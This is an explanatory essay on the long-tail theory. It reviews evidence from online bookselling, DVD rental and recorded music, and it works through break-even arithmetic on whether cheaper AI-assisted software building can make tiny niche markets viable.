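# The long-tail theory of technology and the evidence on falling build costs

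## Why cheaper building should open small markets

The long tail is the mass of products that each sell little, while the few best-sellers make up the head. The name comes from the shape of a sales chart. If a shop ranks its products by popularity and plots the sales of each, the curve starts high, drops steeply and then runs on for a long way just above zero. The long-tail theory of technology holds that when products become cheaper to make and deliver, markets too small to repay the old costs become worth serving, often by small firms. Such niche markets are groups of buyers who share a need but are too few to attract products made for everyone.

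Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of *Wired*, set out the long-tail theory in an October 2004 article and expanded it into a book in 2006. He wrote mostly about music, films and books. Within a year of the article, programmers were applying the theory to software, and people have since used it to make predictions about artificial intelligence. Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps, have sharply cut the cost of a first working version of a program. If the theory holds for software, developers should start making programs for groups as small as a few hundred driving instructors or a few dozen pharmacies. Whether they do depends on how much of the cost of serving such groups came from building the software.

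### Anderson's argument

The argument starts with the rent that shops and cinemas pay. In *The Long Tail*, Anderson estimated that an average cinema would not show a film unless it drew at least 1,500 people over two weeks. A record shop had to sell about two copies of a CD each year to pay for the half inch of shelf it took up. The buyers also had to live nearby, because, as Anderson wrote, "an audience too thinly spread is the same as no audience at all". For example, *Lagaan*, a highly rated Hindi film, opened on two screens in the United States, although about 1.7 million Indians lived there.

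An online shop avoids most of that rent and can sell to the whole country. A postal rental service can do as well with a film that one person in each town wants to see as with a film that several thousand people want in one city. For purely digital goods, an obscure title earns the same margin as a hit. Anderson used sales figures from Amazon, Netflix and the music service Rhapsody to argue that obscure titles together could form a market to rival that for hits. He advised the owners of archives to release everything, since judging a title's prospects would cost more than putting it on sale. Economists later used the term "random long tail" for a related gain, which comes from launching many products when nobody can predict which will succeed.

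The 2006 book names three forces behind the change, which Slee (2007) quotes and criticizes in detail in *The Long Tail 4*, a reader's companion. Cheaper tools, above all the personal computer, let more people make things. The internet cuts the cost of distributing those things. Discovery, through recommendations, links and the like, connects buyers with products they would otherwise never have come across. In a passage that steves2cents (2006) copied from the book, production fills the tail and distribution makes it available, but the two are not enough until people can find what they want.

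Anderson had in mind the failure of MP3.com, which Michael Robertson started in 1997 and which let any band upload its music. Struggling bands mostly found no new listeners, which Anderson attributed to the site having almost no familiar music from which visitors could start exploring. In The Marketing Society's *The Long Tail*, his summary of the book, he added that demand has to follow the new supply or the tail withers, a condition that later enthusiasts tend to drop. Knowledge at Wharton (2005), the business school's magazine, reported a talk in which he predicted that the head of the curve, where the hits are, would stay substantial. He expected gains in the middle, among existing goods that lacked distribution, and at the far end, where new means of distribution would make new goods possible.

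### Stocking an old film and making a new one

Nearly all of the article's evidence concerns goods that already existed. The article opens with *Touching the Void*, a mountaineering book that Joe Simpson wrote in 1988. It was almost out of print a decade later, when Amazon began recommending it to readers of a newer climbing book and its sales took off. Similarly, the American broadcaster PBS had produced the documentary *Daughter from Danang* but had no plans for a DVD. Netflix offered to handle the manufacturing in return for exclusive rights, and tens of thousands of rentals followed. Anderson noted that much of the tail was older material whose owners had long since recovered its cost or given up on doing so.

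His pricing arithmetic shows the same thing. To work out what a downloaded song should cost, he removed the costs of discs, distribution and shops but left the costs of finding, making and marketing the music unchanged. For a popular album, those remaining costs came to around 60 cents a track, while delivery, which the internet had made cheaper, came to about 17 cents.

Slee complained in 2007 that Anderson had not separated the cost of the first copy from the cost of each later copy. The claim about AI concerns the first, which is larger. It is a fixed cost, meaning one that does not depend on the number of customers. For software, fixed cost consists of the build cost, which is the one-off cost of the first working version, and most of the maintenance. The cost of each later copy is a marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer. Slee pointed out that a ticket for Jim Jarmusch's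 low-budget *Coffee and Cigarettes* had cost him about as much as one for *The Return of the King*, so cheap production had not made the ticket cheap. He was right, but cheap production does reduce the number of tickets a film must sell before its makers get their money back. Anderson's book is little help on this point. Its chapter on the new producers tells a story about amateur astronomers in 1987, and Slee objected in *The Long Tail 5* that the story involves no market and predates the web.

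The economist Joel Waldfogel's work provides a better foundation. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) examined 246 American radio markets, where running a station costs much the same however many people tune in. Cities with more black residents had more stations aimed at black listeners, and a larger share of their black residents listened. A larger white population did not benefit black listeners and may have slightly harmed them. Small groups therefore got less variety. Newspapers were a starker case, according to a Knowledge at Wharton article on Waldfogel's later book, *The Tyranny of the Market*. A typical American city has one major paper, and black residents were less likely to subscribe where the white population was larger, because the paper leaned towards white readers' tastes.

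Waldfogel traces the problem to two conditions, substantial fixed costs and groups of buyers who want different things. In *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) call the basic pattern well documented. A larger market helps because it gathers more people with the same unusual taste, as Anderson's online shops did. Technology that makes it cheaper to tailor a product also helps, and coding agents are supposed to do this.

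The prediction that better programming tools will open tiny markets is more than twenty years old. Kraus (2005), in *The long tail of software*, argued that every business runs on dozens of processes, many of them specific to a small group of firms, such as the way an architecture practice passes messages between its clients and the city planning office. Software for these processes had been too hard and expensive to write and too brittle to adapt, so people made do with spreadsheets and email. The industry had served "dozens of markets of millions" and neglected "millions of markets of dozens". Kraus had a product to sell, a platform called JotSpot for building small applications. In October of the same year, Hibbs (2005), in *The Longest Tail*, reported a conference talk in which Nathaniel Talbott said that Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for writing web applications, was making it feasible to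 write software for a couple of dozen people. After Anderson's book appeared, Microsoft's *The Forces of Long Tail Software and Services* listed more such tools but acknowledged that nobody had yet shown long-tail software to be a profitable business.

The size of the saving has changed. Be There Soon's *What it means when costs fall 99%* describes three colleagues who made more than a hundred versions of a web application for viewing shipments in about eight hours, for under $1,000. It says that three years earlier this would have cost around $100,000 and taken a full team at least a month. The older figures are the author's own estimate, the application is simple, and the comparison covers only building. Like Waldfogel, the article argues that vendors design for the middle of the market because they must recover a large cost from a limited number of customers, and that everyone else has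 to adapt their work to the product.

Arbesman (2026) concludes in *Software Finds Its Natural Size* that a product for a niche audience can now reach a prototype quickly and may soon cover its own costs without venture capital or a giant market. In *Tools and the long tail* (2025), on Seth's Blog, the marketing writer Seth Godin forecast that the number of software companies would grow from hundreds to millions within a few years. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that lower development costs make individual, situational and even temporary uses worth the effort, but it leaves open the empirical question of whether total demand for software grows disproportionately as a result.

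### The break-even audience

A vendor can afford to build because it spreads the cost over many buyers, as Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, observe. The break-even audience is the smallest number of customers at which a product repays all its costs:

> customers needed = (build cost + maintenance) ÷ (margin per customer over the product's life − customer acquisition cost)

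The margin is the price less the cost of serving that customer. Customer acquisition cost is what the seller spends to win one customer.

An invented example shows how the parts interact. A firm is thinking of writing software for a small trade in which it could win, at most, 200 customers. It expects to sell the product for three years at $600 a year. Serving each customer costs $200 a year, winning each one costs $300, and keeping the program in working order costs $40,000 a year. A customer then leaves the firm $400 a year, or $1,200 over three years, and $900 after the firm has recovered the cost of winning them. Three years of maintenance come to $120,000. Dividing the fixed costs by $900 gives, to the nearest customer:

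| Build cost | Build cost plus three years' maintenance | Customers needed |
|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $520,000 | 578 |
| $100,000 | $220,000 | 244 |
| $40,000 | $160,000 | 178 |
| $0 | $120,000 | 133 |

At a build cost of $400,000, the firm would need almost three times as many customers as it could ever win. Even if that cost fell by three-quarters, the product would not be viable. It becomes viable only below $60,000, where, as the theory predicts, a trade that no sensible firm would have served before can support a business.

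Further savings on building matter less and less. Halving a build cost of $400,000 reduces the number of customers the firm needs by 222, while halving one of $40,000 reduces it by 22. By that stage maintenance makes up three-quarters of the fixed cost, and the firm would need two-thirds of the trade even if building were free.

Those other costs may change too. If AI also halved the maintenance bill, a program that cost $40,000 to build would need 111 customers instead of 178. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), which covers companies choosing between building their own software and buying it, predicts that agents will cut development cost substantially but running cost only in part. It also lists costs that agents add, including fees for the AI models, checks on the code they write and the work of connecting new applications to old systems. Malo and colleagues likewise count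 verification and the expected cost of failure separately from implementation, and they leave open whether better agents reduce either. Their list is for organisations building for themselves, but a firm selling to a small trade also has to check its program and answer for its faults.

The example is also optimistic in assuming that every customer stays for the full three years. If the average customer left after eighteen months, each would bring in only $300 after the cost of winning them. At a build cost of $40,000, the firm would need 533 customers in a trade with only 200 potential customers.

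### The megaphone argument

Many people who sell software for a living doubt that the build cost was ever the main obstacle. Their objection, the megaphone argument, is that AI has made products cheap to build, but getting buyers to hear of a product and trust it costs as much as before, and possibly more now that so many other sellers are competing for attention.

Company accounts suggest that building a product is only one of a software firm's main costs. SaaS Capital's *2026 Spending Benchmarks for Private B2B SaaS Companies* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 private firms that sell software to businesses by subscription. The median firm spent 22% of its recurring revenue on research and development, 15% on selling, 8% on marketing, 9% on support, 5% on hosting and 15% on administration. Finding customers therefore cost about as much as making the product. Research and development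 normally includes upkeep and new features, so the first version takes less than the full 22%. SaaS Capital lends money to such firms, and the firms that answer its survey have already found a market. A two-person company serving one trade would divide its money differently. But companies of any size have to build, maintain, sell and support their products, and coding agents affect the cost of building most directly.

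The invented firm shows how much selling costs can matter. If winning a customer cost $600 instead of $300, the firm would need all 200 of its possible customers even if building were free. Microsoft's post gave a reason to expect such costs: selling software takes trust, reputation and marketing as well as delivering a file, and a small business owner is more likely to buy from an established marketplace than from an unknown developer's website.

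It is less clear that these costs are rising. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) argues that they should matter more under free entry, where new sellers keep arriving until the expected profit is zero, because buyers' attention does not grow with the number of products. Yet HiBob's *2025 SaaS Performance Metrics Benchmarks* (2025) reports that software firms' sales and marketing spending per dollar of new recurring revenue fell 12% during 2024. That measure combines new customers with existing ones who bought more and already knew the seller, so it is weak evidence of what an unknown newcomer pays.

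Rivals are a separate difficulty. Saar, the head of the company Tailor Brands, concedes in the opinion article *AI is making small markets big enough* that if AI lets one person serve a niche, it lets a hundred others do so, and large companies too. In the invented trade, a single seller with no build cost needs 133 of the 200 customers to break even. Two sellers who split the trade evenly would have 100 each, and both would lose money. If price competition pushed the subscription from $600 to $450 a year, a firm with no build cost would need 267 customers, more than the trade has.

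Saar answers that small businesses in mature industries survive by knowing their customers, as craft brewers did against the industrial lagers. This is an analogy, and Saar's own cases are imagined. One is a pharmacy tool that turns a profit at forty subscribers, and the other is a tool for driving instructors that needs three hundred. The underlying economic point is sound, though, because the cost of reaching customers depends on who is selling. A pharmacist who already knows the other pharmacists in the city, or a driving instructor who writes for the trade newsletter, may win customers for the cost of a few messages. If the invented firm could win its customers for nothing, it could afford a build cost of up to $120,000, twice the earlier limit, and at a build cost of $40,000 it would need 133 customers instead of 178.

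The SaaS Capital survey partly fits this. Firms with outside investors spent 70% more on sales and twice as much on marketing as firms without them, and they grew faster, at a median of 25% a year compared with 20%. Some of software companies' spending on selling therefore goes toward faster growth, which a firm content to serve one trade can do without. The figures do not show what either kind of firm paid per customer.

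Being an insider does not reduce maintenance costs, however. The $40,000 a year in the worked example comes to $1,000 for each of Saar's forty pharmacies, before support calls. The business needs a high price, a program that rarely breaks, or an owner willing to maintain it unpaid in the evenings. The insider's advantage also shrinks once all their friends have signed up.

A fall in build costs can open a small market, or the market can stay closed because something else was keeping it closed. To tell which has happened in a given trade, one has to know what became cheaper, which could be making the product, stocking it, keeping it running or reaching the people who want it. One also has to know who entered, since lower costs may bring in small specialists, amateurs who don't seek profit, the large firms already there, or buyers building their own. It also matters what people used. A count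 of new products is little help here, as Anderson recognised when he measured the tail by the people who gravitate to it. Finally, one has to know who gained. It may be the sellers, the platforms that carry their products, or the buyers, who can gain consumer surplus (the value they get from a product above what they pay for it) even in a market where almost no seller makes a living.

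## Online bookshops and film rental: stocking obscure titles becomes cheap

A physical bookshop in the early 2000s stocked between 40,000 and 100,000 titles, while Amazon and its online rivals offered nearly all of the more than three million books then in print. Erik Brynjolfsson, Yu Hu and Michael Smith explained the gap in *From Niches to Riches*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. An online seller can store a title in one warehouse, often on cheap land, instead of in every branch. If a distributor posts the book straight to the buyer, the seller only has to add a line to a database. Film rental changed in the same way once companies such as Netflix began posting DVDs to subscribers.

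Printing small quantities also became cheaper, though writing a book took as long as before. An ordinary print run was economical only for 1,000 copies or more, whereas print-on-demand machines let authors and small publishers produce single copies for around $3 each.

### Estimating sales from Amazon's ranks

Amazon does not publish how many copies a book sells, but it does publish each book's sales rank. In 2003, Brynjolfsson, Smith and Hu, in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, used the ranks to estimate how much of Amazon's trade lay in books that ordinary shops did not carry. They had 901 weekly observations for which they knew both the rank and the number of copies sold, and they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the two. A line of this kind is a power law, in which a given percentage rise in rank always brings the same percentage fall in sales. Brynjolfsson, Hu and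 Smith, in *A Longer Tail?*, later reprinted the result beside new estimates for 2008:

> ln(weekly sales) = 10.526 − 0.871 × ln(weekly sales rank)

Take a book ranked 100,000th. The natural logarithm of its rank is 11.51. Multiplying that by 0.871 and subtracting the product from 10.526 leaves 0.498, and the number whose logarithm is 0.498 is 1.65. The book sells about five copies every three weeks. The same sum for other ranks gives:

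| Sales rank | Copies a week | Copies a year, if the book keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 4,700 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 640 |
| 100,000 | 1.65 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.22 | 12 |

If the line holds for all 2.3 million books in print in 2000, 39% of Amazon's sales came from books ranked beyond 100,000, which the three researchers took as the limit of a large shop's stock. That estimate is partly guesswork, because the most obscure book in their data ranked 961,367th and about an eighth of the estimated sales come from books ranked lower still.

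They then asked how much worse off buyers would have been without these books. A book that no shop stocks is, for the buyer, like a book with a price so high that nobody pays it, so they measured the value that buyers lose as the price climbs from its actual level to that point. The calculation needs the elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If e is the same at every price, the lost value comes to:

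> consumer surplus = spending on niche books ÷ (e − 1)

Book sales totalled $24.6 billion in 2000, and about 6% of purchases were online. Niche books accounted for 39% of online spending, or roughly $576 million. The published estimates of the resulting surplus for buyers range from about $730 million, with an elasticity of 1.79, to $1.03 billion, with an elasticity of 1.56. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors judged this gain to be seven to ten times what buyers got from stronger competition and lower prices online.

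The result depends heavily on the assumed demand curve. Constant elasticity implies that a few readers would pay almost any price for the book they want. The formula also assumes that buyers of niche books would otherwise have gone without them, although some could have ordered a copy through a local shop.

For 2008, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had better data from a large publisher, covering ten weeks of Amazon sales and ranks for 1,598 titles, down to a rank of 5.35 million. They fitted the same kind of line to a subsample with the same spread of ranks as in 2000, and the slope was flatter, at −0.613 instead of −0.871. Books ranked below about 15,000th sold more than books at those ranks had in 2000, and books ranked higher sold less. But the points lay much further from the line than before, and a straight line fitted to all the 2008 data put an implausible 83% of sales beyond rank 100,000.

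Two faults in the old method help to explain this. It dropped every book that sold nothing in a given week, because zero has no logarithm, and in 2008 those were more than half of the observations. It also assumed that sales fall with rank at a constant rate, but they fall faster among obscure books. The new method kept the zeros and let the slope change at three points. The slope was −0.78 down to about rank 130,000 and about −1.7 beyond rank 450,000. With these corrections, books beyond rank 100,000 made up 36.7% of sales, and the surplus for 2008 was between $3.93 billion and $5.04 billion.

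The researchers concluded that the tail had grown since 2000 and that their first estimate had probably overstated its size. Both may be true, but they did not reanalyze the 2000 data with the new method, so comparing the 39% estimate for 2000 with the later 36.7% cannot show whether the share rose. The fivefold rise in surplus comes from growth in online spending on books, which their own figures imply was at least fivefold over the same eight years.

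Anderson's 2004 article claimed that most of Amazon's book sales came from outside its top 130,000 titles, the number an average Barnes & Noble carried. In *The beginner's guide to critiquing the Long Tail*, he gave the exact figure as 57%, said the analysis behind it appeared to have undercounted the best-sellers, and asked readers to use the 25% in his book instead.

### Shares of a catalogue and numbers of titles

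Lee Gomes, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, restated the corrected figure in terms of best-sellers. Amazon listed 3.7 million books, and the 100,000 best-sellers, 2.7% of the catalogue, brought in 75% of the sales. In *Lee Gomes responds to Chris Anderson*, he defended this as an equally valid description of the same data.

Anderson thought it a fallacy to measure the concentration of sales by percentage of the catalogue. *The Backlash, Chapter 1* gives his example of a shop with 1,000 items, where the top 100 make half the sales. When the shop adds 99,000 more items, the share of those 100 falls to a quarter. But the top tenth of the catalogue is now 10,000 items instead of 100, and its share may well have risen. A percentage measure can therefore show sales becoming more concentrated while buyers are spreading their purchases over many more titles.

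Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School tested Anderson's theory in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Long Tail Tale* (2008) summarises her findings. She examined more than 32 million plays over three months on Rhapsody, the music service that Anderson had used as evidence, and rentals from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to subscribers. Both plays and rentals were heavily concentrated among the most popular titles. On Quickflix, about 150 titles accounted for nearly a fifth of rentals.

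In a blog reply to Elberse, *Excellent HBR piece challenging the Long Tail*, Anderson (2008) called her analysis rock solid and then recalculated her figures. He defined the head as whatever the largest physical retailer stocks and the tail as everything else. That retailer was Wal-Mart for music, with about 10,000 tracks, and Blockbuster for films, with about 3,000 titles.

| Service | Titles | Share of use, top 1% | Share of use, top 10% | Share of use beyond a shop's stock |
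|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhapsody | over 1 million | 32% | 78% | 68% |
| Quickflix | 18,000 | 18% | 48% | 30% |

Rhapsody is the more concentrated of the two by Elberse's measure, but its tail is more than twice as large by Anderson's. Anderson's count is the one to use for estimating how much demand physical shops were failing to serve. Elberse's is more useful to someone thinking of making another song or film, since nearly all new titles land in the nine-tenths of the catalogue that share 22% of the plays.

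Slee complained in The Register (2008) that the long-tail theory came in two versions, a bold one to inspire enthusiasts and a modest one used mainly to answer critics. The modest claim, that many people want things shops do not stock, is consistent with all of these figures. The bolder claim, that the misses together outsell the hits, held for Rhapsody's songs but failed for Amazon's books and Quickflix's films, even by Anderson's own count. Marginal Revolution's *Has “The Long Tail” been refuted?* (2008) gave another reason not to concede the argument to Elberse. It argued that part of the long tail is the creation of new genres, such as blogs, which a study of sales within an existing genre leaves out.

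Elberse also found that customers who rented little kept mostly to popular films, while heavy renters, who averaged at least 50 rentals in six months, also rented obscure ones. Yet all groups rated popular films as more enjoyable than obscure ones, and Elberse called it "a myth that obscure books, films, and songs are treasured". If so, much of the demand for obscure films is extra viewing by film enthusiasts, and there may be few separate audiences that each prefer a particular kind of obscure film. However, average ratings can hide such audiences. According to Anderson's article, Netflix was renting out nearly 100,000 Bollywood films a month in 2004 to viewers whom American cinemas had mostly ignored.

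### Later evidence from film sales and rental

A three-month sample of plays cannot show whether hits are becoming more or less dominant. *Superstars and Underdogs* (Elberse and Oberholzer-Gee, 2006) tracked weekly American sales of about 5,500 video titles from 2000 to 2005. About 50% more titles were selling between one and ten copies a week at the end than at the start, as Anderson predicted. The number selling nothing grew faster, almost doubling according to the working paper's introduction and quadrupling according to its abstract. Fewer titles made up the bulk of sales, though each sold less than the hits of 2000 had. Some of the titles without sales may have been old videotapes, since DVDs rose from 24% to 97% of units sold over the period.

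Netflix ratings gave a similarly mixed result. *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?* (Tan and Netessine, 2013) analysed 100 million ratings that 480,000 subscribers gave to 17,770 films between 2000 and 2005, treating each rating as a viewing. When hits and niche films were defined as a fixed number of titles, both lost share. When they were defined as a fixed percentage of titles, the hits gained, with the top fifth of films rising from 86% of ratings to 90%. The number of films with any ratings had quadrupled, and Tan and Netessine concluded that new titles were arriving faster than viewers could discover them. Like Elberse, they found that niche films were watched mostly by heavy users and received lower ratings.

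Tan, Netessine and Hitt (2017), in *Is Tom Cruise Threatened?*, tried to isolate the effect of a larger catalogue. They estimated that 1,000 extra titles raised the market share of the top 1% of DVDs by 1.96% and cut that of the bottom 1% by 21.29%. They ruled out the explanation that the extra titles simply sold badly and made the hits look bigger by comparison. Each new film drew some demand away from every other film, but proportionately less from the hits than from the niche titles.

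The clearest evidence that the internet changes which films individuals choose comes from a national video chain that was closing its shops. A typical branch had about 2,000 titles, while the chain's postal service had more than 100,000. *How Video Rental Patterns Change as Consumers Move Online* (Zentner, Smith and Kaya, 2012) used records of 49 million rentals over thirty weeks. Each week's 100 most popular films made up 84.6% of rentals in the shops and 35.1% of those by post.

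That difference of almost fifty percentage points could arise because different people use each channel. People with unusual tastes may prefer to rent by post, while those impatient for a new release go to the shop. Zentner and colleagues therefore followed the same households as nearby shops closed, reasoning that the timing of a closure is unrelated to how much a household wants to see a blockbuster at the time. They ran the analysis once with the number of shops in the area and once with the distance to the nearest one. Their estimates imply that a household that moved all its rentals from the shop to the post would cut its share of top-100 films by 26 or 36 percentage points, depending on the measure. On these estimates, the channel accounts for between half and three-quarters of the difference.

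These figures extrapolate somewhat beyond the data, since losing one shop in the neighbourhood shifted only about 2% of a household's rentals to the postal service. The researchers also could not say why the channel mattered. The cause may be the larger choice or the prominent display of blockbusters in shops. They suggest that some of the tail may also come from the online queue, in which subscribers list the films they want and the company posts the next one. Customers who forget to update their lists may end up with older and less popular films.

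### Search and recommendation

In an online shop with a huge catalogue, buyers see only the titles that appear in its search results, rankings and recommendations. These tools can shift sales toward either popular or obscure titles.

Brynjolfsson, Hu and Simester (2011), in *Goodbye Pareto Principle, Hello Long Tail*, studied a clothing company that sold the same products through a printed catalogue and a website, with the same prices and delivery terms. The top 20% of products made just over 80% of catalogue sales but barely 70% of online sales, according to figures in MIT Sloan Management Review. Wider stock could not explain the difference because the range was identical, so the researchers credited the website's search, browsing and recommendation tools with spreading sales across more products. The closures study gives a reason for caution, because customers who chose to shop online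 may already have had more varied tastes.

Tan and Netessine describe work by Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar that found the opposite tendency in recommendation systems. Most of these systems suggest products that similar customers have bought, so they have no basis for suggesting a product that nobody has bought, and they give people with similar histories the same suggestions. As a result, each person can see more variety while the market as a whole sees less. Suppose ten readers have each bought a different book, and a website then persuades all ten to buy the same eleventh book. Each reader now owns two books instead of one, but the best-selling title's share of sales has risen from a tenth to half.

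Amazon's recommendations revived the mountaineering book *Touching the Void*, and by 2004 it was outselling a newer climbing book by more than two to one. That was good for its author but did little for other obscure books. Still, Gal Oestreicher-Singer and Arun Sundararajan compared 200 product categories on Amazon and found that sales were more evenly spread in those where recommendations had more influence. The effect of recommendations seems to depend on how the system is designed and how much sales history it needs before it suggests a title.

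### Buyers, retailers and authors

Buyers clearly gained from access to books they would have struggled to find in a shop. Even if their surplus in 2000 was half the published estimate, it was several hundred million dollars.

The retailer gained from the combined sales of titles that each sold very few copies. The rank formula for 2000 implies that Amazon sold about 636,000 copies a week of books ranked beyond 100,000. Obscure stock also brings in customers who then buy other things. Messy Matters' *Anatomy of the Long Tail* argues that a shop deciding whether to carry an unpopular title should consider how many customers it will gain, because stocking more titles raises customers' satisfaction by much more than it raises direct sales. Anderson's 2004 article makes a similar point about Netflix, where unusual films attracted new subscribers and so reduced the cost of acquiring them.

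The author of one obscure book benefits far less. Those 636,000 copies a week were spread over 2.2 million titles, an average of about 15 copies a year each. An author who earns $2 a copy and values the time spent writing at $10,000 would have to sell 5,000 copies to break even. A book ranked 1,000th sells fewer than that in a year, and one ranked 100,000th would take 58 years to sell that many. Most digital songs also sold few copies. Slate reported from Elberse's work that 91% of the nearly four million songs on sale in 2007 sold fewer than 100 copies that year, and 24% sold exactly one.

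Even a dozen sales a year gave the author of an older book a small bonus, because the book's costs had already been paid. The number of new titles published in the United States each year rose by 72% between 1995 and 2004, and most of the increase came from small publishing houses and self-publishers. Print-on-demand had removed the need to pay for 1,000 copies in advance, which would have been more than eighty years' supply of a book selling 12 a year. Anderson told authors who asked about the money that the rewards of the tail include attention and reputation, and that it was up to them to turn these into income, perhaps by playing a concert.

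## Recorded music: recording becomes cheap and hits are hard to predict

Making a record used to take a studio, an engineer, a pressing plant and shops willing to carry the discs. By the early 2000s a musician could record on a home computer and release the result as a file. This lowered the cost of making the first copy of a new song, whereas online bookshops had mainly made it cheaper to stock and sell existing books.

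Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by about 70% after 1999, and the major record companies warned that investment in new music would dry up. Instead, the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, according to Nielsen sales data cited in Aguiar and Waldfogel's *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (2018). They attribute the growth to the falling costs of production, promotion and distribution, and ask how much the extra songs were worth to listeners.

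### Adding songs when nobody can pick the hits

Suppose that a label releases a song whenever it expects the revenue to exceed the cost, T. Its forecast contains some error:

> expected revenue = true revenue + error

If the cost falls from T to T′, the label also releases the songs it expects to earn between T′ and T. When the error is always zero, those songs do earn between T′ and T, so each sells less than the worst-selling song already on the market. The gain is then like that from a longer shelf, because listeners get more songs but no new hits.

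When the error is large, some of the added songs earn far more than T, because labels had passed over future hits that they could not recognise. If labels knew nothing about a song's prospects, the songs they released at the old cost would be a random sample, and the added ones would be just as good on average. Aguiar and Waldfogel call the gain from these added songs the random long tail, or the long tail in production.

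Suppose cheaper recording leads to the release of 20 more songs. If labels had already released everything better, each new song might be worth 1 to listeners, and together they would add 20. If instead each has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1, its average value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, and the 20 songs add 218 on average. There is still a 12% chance that none of them is a hit and they add only 20.

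The sum leaves out substitution. A listener who takes up a new song may play or buy an old one less, so the true gain is smaller in both cases.

### Estimating the gain for American listeners

To allow for substitution, Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated a model of demand from the 2011 sales of digital singles in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries. In the model, each person decides every month whether to buy one song or none. A song's appeal, δ, is its value to the average buyer, and the economists worked it out backwards from sales:

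> δ = ln(s) − ln(s₀) − σ × ln(s ÷ (1 − s₀))

Here s is the share of these monthly choices that go to the song, and s₀ is the share in which people buy nothing. σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how closely songs substitute for one another. If σ were 0, tripling the number of equally appealing songs would triple the ratio of purchases to decisions not to buy. If σ were close to 1, the new songs would take almost all their sales from existing ones. The economists' preferred estimate was 0.751. At that value, tripling the number of equally appealing songs raises the ratio by about 31%.

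Estimating σ is difficult because a song's share of sales appears on both sides of the equation. The paper addresses this by comparing countries of different sizes. More populous countries have more songs on sale, which reduces each song's share for reasons unrelated to how much people there like music. The paper's other methods gave values of σ from 0.51 to 0.79.

They then estimated how well a label could have predicted a new song's appeal. Facts available at release, such as the artist's past sales, genre and years in the business, explained about a fifth of the variation in appeal among new American songs. Adding which of 13,507 labels released the song raised that to 41%, since labels with better prospects tend to sign more promising artists. But this model was fitted to the 2011 results, which no label could have known in advance. When they fitted it to 2010 releases and applied it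 to those of 2011, it explained 32%, and they used this as their main forecast.

They then removed two-thirds of the new American songs of 2011, about 90,000 titles, from a catalogue of more than two million and calculated how much worse off buyers would have been. They did this once by removing the songs that sold least, as if labels had perfect foresight, and once by removing those with the lowest sales forecasts. They also inferred the cost of releasing a song by assuming free entry, under which labels keep releasing songs until the last one is expected to earn only what it cost.

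| How labels choose songs | Implied cost per song with a third of the releases | Implied cost per song with all the releases | Gain to buyers | Gain to buyers and sellers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | $134 | $6 | $0.51 million | $6.20 million |
| Imperfect forecasts | $1,792 | $19 | $10.09 million | $71.72 million |

Buyers gained almost twenty times as much with imperfect forecasts as with perfect foresight. Including sellers' revenue and costs lowers the ratio to between eleven and twelve.

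The study's main estimate has changed between versions. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015), an early version with the same title, put the gain to buyers at more than fifteen times the conventional one. The abstract of the working paper, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2016), described the gain as larger "perhaps by more than an order of magnitude". The published article gives ratios of nearly 20 for buyers and more than 10 for overall welfare, both consistent with that wording.

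The ratio for buyers stays close to 20 whether σ, the assumed substitution between songs, is 0 or 0.9, but it depends heavily on the quality of the forecast. With the model that explained 41% of the variation, the ratio fell to 13. In another test, adding an artificial clue to each song's true appeal raised the explained share from 32% to 43% and lowered the ratio to 7.6.

The forecast is the weakest point of the estimate. An economist's forecast from past sales and genre may be worse than that of a label's staff, who have met the artist and heard the song. Including the label's identity in the forecast captures some of what the staff know, but nobody can observe how much is missing. The better labels are at judging songs, the closer the ratio is to 1. The ratio of twenty is therefore best read as the result for one level of forecasting accuracy. In tests with somewhat better forecasts, the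 gain was still several times the conventional one.

Buyers' gain of $10 million is small compared with American recorded music sales of $7 billion in 2011. Aguiar and Waldfogel put the gain for 2011 at about $43 million when they counted the extra songs from every year since 1999. They also calculated that buyers would have lost $86 million if they could choose only from the 100,000 most popular songs of any age. The conventional long tail was thus worth more in total, and the multiple of twenty applies only when the two mechanisms add the same number of songs. Their data cover only paid downloads, which they scaled up to represent the whole market. They had no prices for individual songs, and the dollar figures assume that sellers set the price that maximised revenue.

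### What a random long tail needs

The first requirement is that trials be cheap. On these estimates, the 90,000 extra songs were worth an average of about $112 each to buyers in their first year, beyond what they paid. That justifies spending $19 on a song but not $1,792. Both costs are estimated from expected first-year sales, so they are not actual recording costs, and a recording may also earn money from later sales and concerts. Many musicians also record for pleasure and would release a song even if they didn't expect to recover the cost.

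For the gain to be large, success also has to be hard to predict. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite estimates that roughly one in ten new films makes money, with similar figures for books and music. Their best evidence for music is that independent labels, which mostly sign artists the majors have passed over, have released a growing share of the best-selling records since 2000. If the majors could recognise every future hit, they would have signed those artists themselves. Suppose labels in the invented case could spot half the hits in advance. They would have released those songs while recording was still expensive, and each of the 20 remaining songs would have only about a 5% chance of success. The average gain would fall from 218 to 119.

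Listeners must also be able to find the good songs. If half the hits among the 20 songs went unnoticed and were worth no more than the others, the gain would again be 119. In the 2016 working paper, Aguiar and Waldfogel explain how discovery changed. Radio stations used to choose a few of the songs that labels sent them and play each one to thousands of people, many of whom did not like it. Online services such as Pandora suggest songs similar to music a listener already enjoys, so testing a new song takes less listening time. Reviews also became easier to find. The growing success of independent labels suggests that these methods worked, but the economists' calculation leaves out the time listeners spend searching.

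The value of unpredictability also depends on how large a success can be. A song that does better than expected can sell to millions of people at almost no extra cost, but a program for a trade with 200 possible customers cannot, however good it is. The random long tail therefore offers more to developers whose product might spread beyond its first audience than to those serving a closed niche market.

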